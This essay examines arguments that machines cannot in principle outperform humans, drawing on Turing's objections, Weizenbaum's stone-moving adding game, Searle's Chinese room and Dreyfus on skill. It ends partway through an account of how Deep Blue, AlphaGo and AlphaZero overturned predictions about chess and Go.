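# Can machines in principle outperform humans? The arguments from games, individuality and spontaneity

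## What the arguments claim and what would test them

Computers have overtaken people at one task after another since the 1940s, beginning with arithmetic. Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether that progress has a ceiling. Some think the way to find out is to build machines and test them. Others argue that something in the nature of computation will always keep computers below the human level at the things that matter most. Ada Lovelace made an early version of this argument in 1843, about a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed, and later writers have restated it for newer machines.

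The argument commonly takes three forms, based on rules, individuality and spontaneity. The first is that a computer follows instructions, which are like the rules of a game because they determine which moves are legal and refer to nothing beyond the board. Most of life is not such a game, so on this view a computer will always be unable to cope outside one. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made this comparison with a small adding game. The second is that two copies of a program are the same program, whereas each person is an individual with a unique history, and what people achieve supposedly depends on that individuality. The third is that people do things that nobody foresaw, including themselves, whereas an engineer can only put into a machine what the engineer has thought of, so anything surprising a machine does is either planned or merely random.

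All three arguments go from a claim about what computers are to a prediction about what they will never do. We need a few terms to judge that step.

### Computers in theory

An *effective procedure*, or algorithm, is a finite list of instructions that someone can carry out step by step without judgement, such as the method for long multiplication. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained the digital computer by describing a clerk who follows a book of rules, has an unlimited supply of paper and may not depart from the rules in any detail.

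In 1936 Turing had already reduced the clerk to an abstract model, the *Turing machine*, in which a marker reads and rewrites symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. For example, a table with two rules can add one to a row of strokes. The machine moves right when it reads a stroke, and writes a stroke and stops when it reads a blank square. A *universal machine* is a Turing machine that can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then do what that machine would do. This is why one laptop can run both a tax program and a chess program. Turing pointed out that, apart from considerations of speed, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new job.

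A *formal system* is a set of symbols with rules for rearranging them that don't depend on what the symbols mean. For example, a clerk could correctly apply the logician's rule "from P, and from 'if P then Q', write Q" without knowing that the letters stand for anything. This independence from meaning is why people compare computing to games.

The *Church–Turing thesis* is commonly stated as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). Nobody has proved this, and Turing did not expect a proof, because "effective" is an informal notion. As evidence for the thesis, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) report in *Are people smarter than machines?* that there are no known counterexamples and that quite different formal definitions converge on the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that writers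 on the mind often misunderstand the thesis. It concerns what a person can do by following an algorithm, and leaves open whether everything a person does follows an algorithm.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) defends a stronger, physical version, on which no physical process computes a function that a Turing machine cannot compute. If he is right and brains are physical, the restriction applies to brains as well as computers.

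Much of present-day AI consists of *learned systems*, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote for the task. The computer still executes an effective procedure, mostly multiplication and addition, but no line of the program specifies how to recognise a face or choose a move. A *large language model* is a learned system trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with software tools.

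One machine can therefore have several true descriptions, at what philosophers call different *levels of description*. An engineer may describe a chess program as switching circuits, while an opponent may describe it as defending its king. "It only follows rules" can be a correct description of the circuits and still explain very little about the chess.

### Doing and understanding

A *performance claim* is about what a system can achieve on a task, whatever goes on inside it. A *claim about understanding* is used here to mean the claim that a system lacks meaning, experience or purposes of its own, however well it performs. The claim about understanding is true of a pocket calculator, which grasps nothing about numbers, but the calculator can still out-multiply an accountant. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once, because he would be slow and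 inaccurate at arithmetic.

The two claims are easy to confuse when the task is a nobler one. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Even if readers preferred the machine's poems in every blind comparison, Jefferson would have no reason to change his mind, because his condition concerns the poem's origin, not its quality.

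Some writers now defend only the claim about understanding. The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski does so in *Die vierte Kränkung* (roughly "The fourth blow"), a short book of 2026. The title alludes to Sigmund Freud's list of three blows that science had dealt to human vanity: Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we share ancestors with apes, and Freud showed that the unconscious governs the mind. The fourth is that intelligence no longer sets us apart. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, sums up the book as arguing that machines will outdo us in many cognitive domains and perhaps in all of them. Safranski thinks that spirit (*Geist*) remains human. In the interview behind Krone's *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, he says that we shall soon have no chance at all against AI at mathematics and chess, and that it should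 take over such work. He calls this side of thinking "dead spirit", as opposed to living spirit, which has a body and always comes with a mood and a memory.

That concession leaves very little of the performance claim, though it may not be complete. The book review *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten*, in Watson, lists what AI lacks on this view: feelings, fear, a body, a self, a will, freedom and creative imagination. Most of these concern experience. Creative imagination does too if it means the felt activity of imagining, but if it means coming up with ideas that other people find new and useful, the claim is about performance and needs evidence. The columnist in Mint objects that Safranski simply assumes AI can never become conscious. That is a fair objection to his view of spirit, but it does not affect what he grants about intelligence.

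### Turing's list of objections

Turing's 1950 paper lists nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. One appeals to the immortal soul, one to dread of the consequences, and one to telepathy, for which Turing thought the statistical evidence was overwhelming. Another draws on theorems of mathematical logic, Jefferson's draws on consciousness, and a third draws on the fact that nerves vary continuously while a digital computer moves in distinct steps. The remaining three have lasted longest outside mathematics.

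*Lady Lovelace's objection* comes from her memoir on Babbage's machine. She wrote that the machine had no pretensions to originate anything and could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." In later versions, the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new, or can never take us by surprise.

*The argument from informality of behaviour* is that no set of rules covers what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, yet people manage anyway, so they are not machines. In Turing's example, one rule has us stop at a red traffic light and another has us go at green, but a fault may light both lamps together, and any rule we add for that case may cause trouble in another.

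*The arguments from various disabilities* grant that machines may do everything mentioned so far but claim that no machine will ever do X. Turing's examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and having "as much diversity of behaviour as a man". The last phrase is ambiguous, which matters for individuality. It can mean the range of things that one machine does, which is how Turing took it, or the differences between one machine and the next.

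### Three strengths of "cannot"

"A computer cannot do X" is sometimes a mathematical statement. Some functions have no program, as a counting argument shows. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all programs in a numbered list, and with them all the functions that programs compute. We can then define a new function that differs from the first function on the list at the first input, from the second at the second input, and so on. It differs from every function on the list, so no program computes it. Computing such a function and breaking the laws of physics are the only two things that Fox is confident no machine will ever do.

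In a weaker sense, "cannot" means that something is possible in principle but will never be achieved in practice. Turing pointed out that a table can describe any machine with finitely many states by listing what the machine does next in each state. The computer then running at Manchester had about 10<sup>50,000</sup> states. Its table exists mathematically, but the observable universe has too few atoms to write it down.

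The weakest sense of "cannot" is that no machine has done it yet. Fox recalls that prominent computer scientists announced that no machine would ever invent logical proofs, or beat a 9-dan professional (the top rank) at the board game Go. Machines have since done both. An *in-principle limit* is one that no future machine of the kind could pass. An argument for such a limit needs one of the two stronger senses of "cannot", because a list of present failures, however long, shows only what machines have not done yet.

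### What "outperform" has to mean

"Outperform" is about as vague as "cannot" until someone specifies the comparison. The humans might be average adults, the best living specialist, a team, or the whole species with its libraries. A test must also state how the task is scored and how much time and prior practice each side gets, since an expert with a week is a much stronger opponent than a novice with a minute.

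Turing's own forecast is an example of a fully specified claim. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The forecast is about imitation, not superiority, and plenty of people doubt that the game measures anything important. But it specifies the judge, the task, the time and the pass mark, so events could prove it wrong.

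Turing had earlier asked for "fair play" for the machine in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which Estrada (2017) quotes at length in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*. When a mathematician blunders while trying out a new technique, we overlook it and let him try again, but a machine would probably not get that second chance. Mathematicians have also had long training, so a machine should be trained too, and have contact with people so that it can adapt to their standards. Estrada reads the plea as a protest against a double standard, and notes that one can accept it without believing that machines think. Fair play also requires the machine's supporters to mention when a program has practised on more games than a person could play in several lifetimes.

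Maguire and colleagues doubt that the general question is meaningful. They distinguish *simulating* a human ability (imitating it with some finite degree of success) from *emulating* it (matching or exceeding it outright), and they argue that emulation is not well defined. A physical computer only approximates a Turing machine, and nobody can be sure that it will never make an error. The claim that a universal machine can carry out every effective procedure rests on the Church–Turing thesis, which is unproven. People may also have abilities, such as mathematical intuition, that no one can specify, in which case no one could check whether a machine matches those abilities.

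The last obstacle is a small theorem that no finite number of questions can prove that a sealed box does addition. Suppose an examiner passes a box after hearing only right answers. A second box could give the same answers to those questions but a wrong answer to one the examiner never asked. The examiner would have the same evidence about both boxes, and so would wrongly pass the second.

The theorem is correct, but it applies equally to a schoolchild in the box, and nobody concludes that "this child is better at sums than that one" has no meaning. Maguire and colleagues themselves accept that a good test, with questions that are hard to predict and that build on one another, can justify high confidence. The theorem rules out certainty about a perfect match over an unlimited run, but it doesn't affect the claim that a given program beats every living professional under tournament rules.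 Their advice to ask how well particular human abilities resist simulation is sensible, and it leads back to claims about performance on named tasks.

Maguire and colleagues are less convincing about which humans to count. They think that probably no individual will ever again beat the best Go program, but that humanity as a whole stays ahead because people keep designing better ones. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, beat its predecessor AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. They infer from this that humanity must know something about Go that the software does not. But the designers showed that they knew how to build a stronger player, which is a different piece of knowledge, and Maguire and colleagues accept that the designers individually lose to it. And once "humanity" includes the computers it builds, the contest is no longer between humans and machines. Maguire and colleagues themselves go on to call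 any claim to ultimate human superiority a useless intuition.

### Three questions for every argument

An argument from the nature of computers to a ceiling on their achievements has to get past three questions.

1. **Is the premise true of machines?** It may be true of the programs its author knew and false of learned systems, or true of the circuits and false at the level where the skill shows.

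2. **Is the premise false of humans?** Estrada points out that "there are things machines cannot do" does not imply "humans can do things that machines cannot", though critics keep drawing the inference. If people share the supposed defect, the argument suffers from *proving too much*: were it sound, it would also rule out the human ability it is meant to protect.

3. **Does a limit on performance follow?** Grant that computers are bound by rules, or interchangeable, or without any spontaneity, and grant that people are none of these. The critic still has to name a task, and show why the difference must cost the machine points on it.

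## Weizenbaum's adding game: are computers confined to games?

Joseph Weizenbaum, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, which he demonstrated in 1966. It played a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back on them, and Weizenbaum was disturbed by how much its users read into it. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what computers are and what people should not hand over to them. Its early chapters use a game to explain computing to readers who have never programmed. *Computers can only play games*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Underline, retells that explanation and draws a much stronger conclusion from it than Weizenbaum did.

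For Weizenbaum, a machine embodies a law. A steam engine embodies some of the laws of thermodynamics, and a punch press operates the same way whether sheet metal or a worker's hand is in its jaws. Abstract machines embody laws that people made up, and the oldest such machines are games. The rules of chess determine which positions can follow which. They are complete, because every proposed move is either legal or not, and permissive, because a player can usually choose among many legal moves. The rules of Weizenbaum's adding game are not permissive, so the player has no choice of moves.

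### How the game works

The player needs a roll of toilet paper, a supply of white stones, several black stones and a die. Each square of the paper holds a white stone, a black stone or nothing. One more black stone, placed above a square, is the marker. The player turns the die to whichever face the rules require, instead of throwing it, so it works as a small memory.

Before each move the player checks what lies under the marker (three possibilities) and which face of the die is up (six possibilities). That makes 18 states, each with one rule. If we write 1 for a white stone, X for a black stone and 0 for an empty square, the starting position for 2 + 3 is X11X000111X.

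The rules below are a reconstruction. They use Weizenbaum's pieces and layout, but his own 18 rules may differ in detail.

| Die shows | White stone (1) | Empty square (0) | Black stone (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove it, go right, turn die to 2 | Go left | Turn die to 6 |
| 2 | Turn die to 6 | Go right | Go right, turn die to 3 |
| 3 | Go left, turn die to 4 | Go right | Go left, turn die to 4 |
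| 4 | Turn die to 6 | Add a white stone, go left, turn die to 5 | Turn die to 6 |
| 5 | Turn die to 6 | Go left | Go left, turn die to 1 |
| 6 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The game starts with the die at 1 and the marker over the second white stone from the left. These are the first eight moves, with the square under the marker in bold.

| Move | Die | Position before the move | What the player does |
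|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | X1**1**X000111X | Removes the stone, goes right, turns die to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | X10**X**000111X | Goes right, turns die to 3 |
| 3 | 3 | X10X**0**00111X | Goes right |
| 4 | 3 | X10X0**0**0111X | Goes right |
| 5 | 3 | X10X00**0**111X | Goes right |
| 6 | 3 | X10X000**1**11X | Goes left, turns die to 4 |
| 7 | 4 | X10X00**0**111X | Adds a white stone, goes left, turns die to 5 |
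| 8 | 5 | X10X0**0**1111X | Goes left |

One stone has now moved from the left group to the right. The player moves the marker back to the other stone, picks up that stone on move 12 and puts it down on move 18. On move 23 the marker reaches the black stone at the far left. There are no more stones to carry, and the player turns the die to 6. The paper now reads X00X011111X, with five white stones in a row.

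The same rules add any two numbers, as long as the gap in the middle has room for the first. The player never has a choice, and doesn't need to know that the game has anything to do with arithmetic.

### From a strip of stones to any program

Weizenbaum next points out that the rules themselves can go on the paper. Suppose one to six white stones stand for the die faces, one, two and three stones for the readings 1, 0 and X, and one and two stones for the moves left and right. The rule "if the die shows 2 and the marker is over X, leave the X there, go right and turn the die to 3" then becomes 11011101110110111, where each 1 is a white stone and each 0 is an empty square between items. We can lay out the whole rule table this way, using a black stone to end each rule.

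Once the adding rules are written on the paper, a player with a second, more elaborate set of rules could look them up and carry them out. The player could do the same with the rules of any other game of this kind, so the second set of rules would make the game a universal machine.

Weizenbaum concludes that a formal language is literally a game. The permitted strings of symbols are the board positions, and the rules for transforming them are the moves. As in any formal system, these rules are purely syntactic, meaning they don't depend on what the symbols stand for.

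The philosopher John Haugeland made the comparison between computers and games more exact in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). He describes a formal system as a game of moving tokens, specified by its tokens, starting positions and permitted moves. It must also be digital, meaning that players can tell with certainty which token is which and where it stands. Chess is a formal game because a bishop slightly off-centre is still on its square, but billiards isn't, because a millimetre can decide a shot. Haugeland defines a computer as a formal system that makes its own moves.

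Haugeland also explained why such blind games are worth playing. If the rules are well chosen, following them produces results that are correct under an interpretation that is not part of the rules. In the adding game, if we take each group of white stones as a number, the final position always gives the right sum.

### From "computers play games" to "computers can only play games"

The Underline goes further. It argues that the adding machine's language contains only board positions and that all computing is a game of this kind, so a computer cannot refer to the world outside its game or conceive of it. The essay applies this to large language models too, because they differ from the computers of the 1960s only in scale. A guest column in the magazine Salmagundi draws a similar lesson from Weizenbaum, that programs shuffle tokens without knowing what they mean and have changed little in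 their fundamentals since 1976.

The essay illustrates the worry with an example from the writer Nik Prassas. Someone plays a war game on a screen and orders drone strikes without a qualm, believing that none of it is real. Then the player learns that the strikes were real and is horrified. The player's actions are the same whether the war is a game or real, and only what Prassas calls their "moral gravity" differs. The essay suggests that if computers have no sense of that difference, we should be wary of letting them carry out strikes.

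This is a good reason for caution about military AI, but it does not show that a computer must fly the drone badly. The example assumes that what works on the screen works equally well as an attack. It also does not show that humans are better at telling games from reality, because the human player was fooled too and found out only when somebody told them. The remaining difference is that the human is horrified afterwards and the computer is not.

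Weizenbaum himself set no limit on how intelligent machines could become. He argued that, however intelligent they become, there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by human beings," which is a claim about what we should delegate. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, reviewed the book and took its first main point to be that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976) rejected that reading in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and repeated that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance alone that something is impossible.

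Psychotherapy was one of the acts he had in mind. He thought that even if a computer therapist "cured" people, it would lead them to see themselves as objects, and the cure wouldn't justify that harm. He compared it with lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders. He added that he couldn't see how such a system could cure anyone in a full enough sense of the word, but this objection depends on counting the patient's self-image as part of the cure. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his view rests on a distinction between deciding, which is a calculation we could program, and choosing, which takes judgement and so draws on emotions, among other things.

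Weizenbaum did claim that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to ours with respect to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person. A machine might therefore do worse wherever success depends on a shared upbringing. But he named no level of performance that a machine could never reach, and people do learn a good deal about places they did not grow up in.

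### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that following rules for symbols can never add up to understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program but understands none of the Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

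According to the *systems reply*, the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese, and the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply were not persuaded, because a system inside a man's head might understand something that the man doesn't.

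Someone who moves the stones in the adding game may not know that they are adding, but the game as a whole plainly adds. The systems reply is therefore right about what the system does. It is harder to apply to understanding, because we can test whether a sum is correct but have no agreed test for whether a system understands.

Who wins the dispute over the Chinese room hardly matters for the question of performance, because the thought experiment assumes perfect answers from the start. In *From Calculus to Language Game*, the philosopher Christoph Durt observes that it presupposes that a machine can hold a conversation, and so encourages the idea that machines could simulate understanding perfectly. Durt doubts the premise and writes that a rulebook good enough for open conversation probably belongs in books of fairy tales.

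Language models have weakened that doubt by providing a rulebook for open conversation. Running a model is mostly multiplication and addition, so a clerk could in principle work out its replies on paper. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, each fragment of a word would take roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions, or over 6,000 years at one a second. Durt could still say that the rulebook falls short of a perfect simulation, since it is extremely long and its answers are sometimes wrong.

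The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the argument for language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form (the words themselves) and what speakers intend to communicate, and they argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It becomes so good at predicting their messages that it can impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

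This is a prediction of failure as well as a claim about understanding. It is plausible for the octopus, but it doesn't apply well to present-day chatbots, which can give passable advice about bears and sticks. One reason is that they have trained on far more text than two islanders could exchange, including plenty about bears. Another is that many have also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so their training is no longer limited to form. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition can deny that the advice means anything to the chatbot, but it would still help the person facing the bear.

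### Do blind rules make a blind machine?

According to The Underline, meaninglessness is in the computer "at the deepest possible level." We can grant that and still ask whether the other levels are meaningless too. No rule in the adding game mentions numbers, but the game adds. A description of the game in terms of stones leaves out the adding, which matters most to anyone who wants a sum, even though the moves of the stones produce that sum.

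Weizenbaum (1975) relied on the same distinction in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, separating the electrical events inside a computer from the game that the computer plays out. Their details matter no more to the game than how tightly a chess player grips a bishop. He used the distinction to argue that a running program is detached from the real world, as a game of chess is. But the distinction also applies between a chess program's instructions and its style of play.

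A system can be simple at one level and complex at another. Weizenbaum (1975) quotes the computer scientist Herbert Simon, who held that an ant is quite simple as a behaving system, although its cells are demonstrably complex. Conversely, a computer can produce complex behaviour from simple steps. Weizenbaum quotes Simon to criticise him, as an example of how science distorts reality and then treats the distorted picture as complete. The same criticism applies to anyone who treats "it only moves symbols" as a complete account of a program.

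Learning widens the gap between rules and behaviour further. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. Michie drew a bead at random from the right box and made that move. After a win he added beads of the winning colours to the boxes he had used, and after a loss he took the losing beads out. These rules never changed, and none of them specified which move to make, but the machine improved with practice. Its skill was stored in the numbers of beads, which depended on its opponents and on luck.

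Weizenbaum's game also allows the rules of play to change. Once those rules are laid out on the paper in the same stones as everything else, later moves can alter them, even though the underlying rule table stays fixed.

The comparison with a closed board also fails once the board is connected to something outside it. Suppose a turnstile drops a white stone into the left group whenever someone enters a hall by the west door, a second turnstile does the same on the right for the east door, and a latch locks both doors when the final row reaches 500. The rules for moving the stones still require no knowledge of people, and a philosopher may deny that the stones are about people, but the arrangement limits the crowd through an ordinary chain of causes. Searle considered a similar proposal, to put the computer in a robot with a camera and motors, and answered that the camera would only send the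 man in the room more symbols. He may be right about understanding, but that wouldn't prevent the robot from crossing a road safely.

The essay's argument may also rule out understanding in people. If neurons follow physical laws, those laws don't refer to meaning either. No equation for the flow of ions through a membrane refers to Paris, but people still think about Paris, so the absence of meaning from the equations doesn't show that a person understands nothing. A defender can reply that a law of nature merely describes what neurons do, whereas a program prescribes moves in a formal game, and that brains may produce understanding through their biology in a way no formal game could. Searle held a view of this kind. But this reply rests on a claim about brains that nobody has established, and because it concerns only understanding, it doesn't limit what a machine can do.

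Weizenbaum had also been more even-handed about understanding than his later admirers. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that how much understanding is adequate in a conversation depends on its purpose, and that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike.

A narrower claim about understanding still holds, which is that the rules of a formal game do not determine what its pieces stand for. X11X000111X can represent 2 + 3, or two groups of prisoners in neighbouring cells, and nothing in the 18 rules favours one reading over the other. If a machine's symbols mean anything to the machine itself, something besides the rules must give them that meaning. Philosophers disagree about whether causal connections to the world and a history of use would be enough, or whether the machine must also have a body, needs or experience.

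### The claim that machines cannot play at all

Other critics hold nearly the opposite view, that computers never play games. In *Rage against the machine*, the philosopher Alva Noë writes that computers don't play or even compute, and that people use them to do these things, as they use a pencil to write. Noë thinks computer scientists since Turing have mistaken one aspect of games, their clear rules and scores, for the whole. He argues that games are also contests that expose the players. A child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves, and Noë considers that possibility part of the game.

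He says the same about music and language. Pianists have to adapt their hands and posture to the piano, and music comes from their struggle against it. Speakers change their language by arguing about words while using them. On this view, thinking always involves resistance, and a computer has no concerns that could lead it to resist anything.

A related argument comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience as it appears to the person having it. On this view, playing means sharing a contest with somebody who also has hopes and intentions, so someone who plays chess against a computer is only practising, like someone hitting a tennis ball against a wall.

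"Computers can only play games" and "computers cannot play games" may both be true, because they use "play" in different senses. In the first, it means making moves under rules, and in the second, it means taking part in a contest that matters to the player. A chess program may well fail to play in the second sense, but it can still checkmate its opponent. The comparison with the wall fails here because a wall cannot work out where its opponent is weak.

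Some of Noë's claims do bear on performance. He says that nobody can formally specify the inputs and outputs of ordinary speech, which he calls breathy, active and improvised, and that Turing avoided this difficulty by having the players in his imitation game type. But a compact disc specifies sound formally, as 44,100 numbers per second on each channel, and listeners can hear hesitations in a recorded voice. The recording omits the speaker's needs and history, but so do the sound waves that reach a listener in the same room.

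Noë also says that computers make no new games, but there is at least one counterexample. In the 2000s, Cameron Browne wrote a program called Ludi, which recombined the rules of existing board games and tested the resulting games by playing them against itself. One of these games, Yavalath, was sold commercially. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. Browne chose the criteria Ludi used to evaluate games, and the program presumably took no pleasure in Yavalath. Noë could therefore say that Browne invented the game, but then his claim would be about who deserves the credit.

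Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy casts doubt on what both sides assume a game is. Wittgenstein called the many ways people use words *language-games*, and included giving orders, telling jokes and praying. He denied that all games share a single feature. Tennis has rules, but none about how high to throw the ball when serving, and people kicking a ball about in a field may make up the rules as they go along. Being confined to games in this broad sense would hardly limit computers. The essay's argument needs the narrow sense, in which the rules settle everything in advance.

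Durt explains that Wittgenstein had earlier treated meaning as a calculus, much like Weizenbaum's formal game, and arrived at language-games through that account. Durt distinguishes rigid rule-following, which needs no understanding, from creative rule-following, which requires it. The adding game needs only the rigid kind, but open-ended conversation needs the creative kind, because people leave much unsaid and rely on each other to supply the context. Durt considers this an enormous challenge for technology. Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that rules cannot fully capture human skill in general, and the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 now tests whether AI systems can handle games without being told the rules.

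Durt, however, explicitly declines to name any intelligent behaviour that machines could in principle never replicate or simulate. His distinction may also be unwelcome to critics of AI, because if creative rule-following requires understanding, a machine that kept handling unforeseen cases sensibly would be evidence that machines can understand. Anyone who rejected that conclusion would have to give up the claim that creative rule-following requires understanding.

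## Chess and Go: can skill be written as rules?

The argument from informality of behaviour starts from the fact that everyday life, unlike the adding game, doesn't have a rule for every situation. Turing agreed that we can't write down rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together, but he disputed the conclusion that people therefore can't be machines.

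In Turing's reconstruction of the argument, if each of us had a definite set of rules of conduct to live by, we would be no better than machines, but there are no such rules, so we are not machines. This is a fallacy, because the same reasoning would show that a dog is not an animal: if it were a cat it would be an animal, but it is not a cat.

Turing suspected that people were confusing *rules of conduct* with *laws of behaviour*. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Putting laws of behaviour into the argument repairs its logic, because Turing accepted that anything without such laws is not a machine. But the critic then has to show that no complete laws of behaviour govern people, and we can never say that we have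 searched enough. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number.

So behaviour that looks lawless from outside can still be completely lawful. That leaves open whether a computer can match skills that people cannot put into words. For decades, researchers tested this mainly on board games.

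### Dreyfus and the expert's eye

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that skill cannot be written as rules, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The book traces the hope of writing down all skill back to Plato, who thought that cooks and poets have no real knowledge because they can't state what they do as explicit instructions. Leibniz thought that the unwritten skills of the trades could be written down too, since practice is "at bottom just another theory more complex and particular." Dreyfus rejected both views. He thought that skilled people do have real knowledge, but that nobody can turn all of it into instructions.

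Dreyfus argued that a chess master first zeroes in on the part of the board that matters and only then counts out moves and replies. Counting out is easy to program, but zeroing in depends on a sense of the whole position. He thought a machine that has to build up the whole from separate facts would always struggle to tell which facts are relevant.

Go shows what he meant. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more territory. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A beginner might adopt the rule "if your group is down to one liberty, save it". But as *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) explains, whether to answer such a threat depends on how much the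 stones are worth and what other moves are available. Sometimes it is better to give them up and play elsewhere. As with the traffic lights, the rule needs an exception, and applying that exception requires judging the whole board.

The record of chess programs seemed to support Dreyfus's view. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the program he wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A later program, MacHack, beat Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, and won a few tournament games, but then stopped improving. Dreyfus rated the computer of 1972 as "at best a class C amateur" and wrote that such a plateau was to be expected, given the limitations of digital computers.

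He classed chess and Go as games with exact rules but too many possibilities to work through, so in practice a player needs insight. He did not claim that chess is beyond formal description. His view fits the middle sense of "cannot" set out earlier, that something is possible in principle but never achieved in practice.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expected machines to get further but drew a similar lesson about what chess requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would have general intelligence rather than only play chess, and would be as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, such a program might answer that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

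### How Deep Blue won at chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It could only play chess, and it won mostly by calculating possible sequences of moves.

The basic method is to look ahead and assume that the opponent will choose the best reply. Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to us, and move B allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +1 and 0. Move A could lead to the +3 position, but a competent opponent will choose the reply that leads to −5. Move B guarantees at least 0, so the program plays B. A chess program applies the same reasoning many moves deep, and it needs an *evaluation function* to give a number to each position where the search stops.

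The difficulty is the number of positions. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, two moves by each side give 35<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.5 million, sequences. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed in 1950 that a program should examine only the important variations, but this again requires knowing which ones are important. Deep Blue's engineers reduced that problem by brute force, using special-purpose chips that examined up to 200 million positions a second. The evaluation function weighed some 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and the engineers set many of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters.

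Deep Blue therefore refuted the forecast about chess, but not the description of chess masters. Kasparov examined perhaps a few positions a second, so he must have had a very good way of ignoring the rest. A machine with a much cruder way of ignoring positions could compensate by examining them faster.

### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned to see

The same approach failed in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves, so two moves by each side give nearly 4 billion sequences, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Programmers also had no good evaluation function. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but in Go a stone may be worth a great deal or nothing depending on stones on the far side of the board. Strong players could often see who was ahead but could not explain how they knew. Before 2016, the best programs needed a head start of several stones to beat professionals.

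DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced hand-written rules for judging moves and positions with two learned systems. The *policy network* gives each possible move in a position a probability, and the *value network* estimates the chance of winning from that position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong human players' games, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. In a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which spent most of its effort on moves that the policy network rated as promising and that kept turning out well as the search continued.

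In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game, it played move 37 so unexpectedly high on the board that some professional commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's policy network had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there, but its search rated the move highly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the move defied centuries of conventional wisdom and opened up new strategies to human players. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones that the policy network had also rated at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly, and its estimate of its winning chances stayed high for several more moves before falling sharply.

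AlphaZero (2017), a successor to AlphaGo, started with the rules and random play, and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself. AlphaGo had learned from human games, so one could say it borrowed human insight, but AlphaZero had no human games to learn from. At each turn its network suggests moves, and a search examines them and usually finds a better one. Training then adjusts the network so that it would suggest the better move straight away. The network also learns to predict who will win. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

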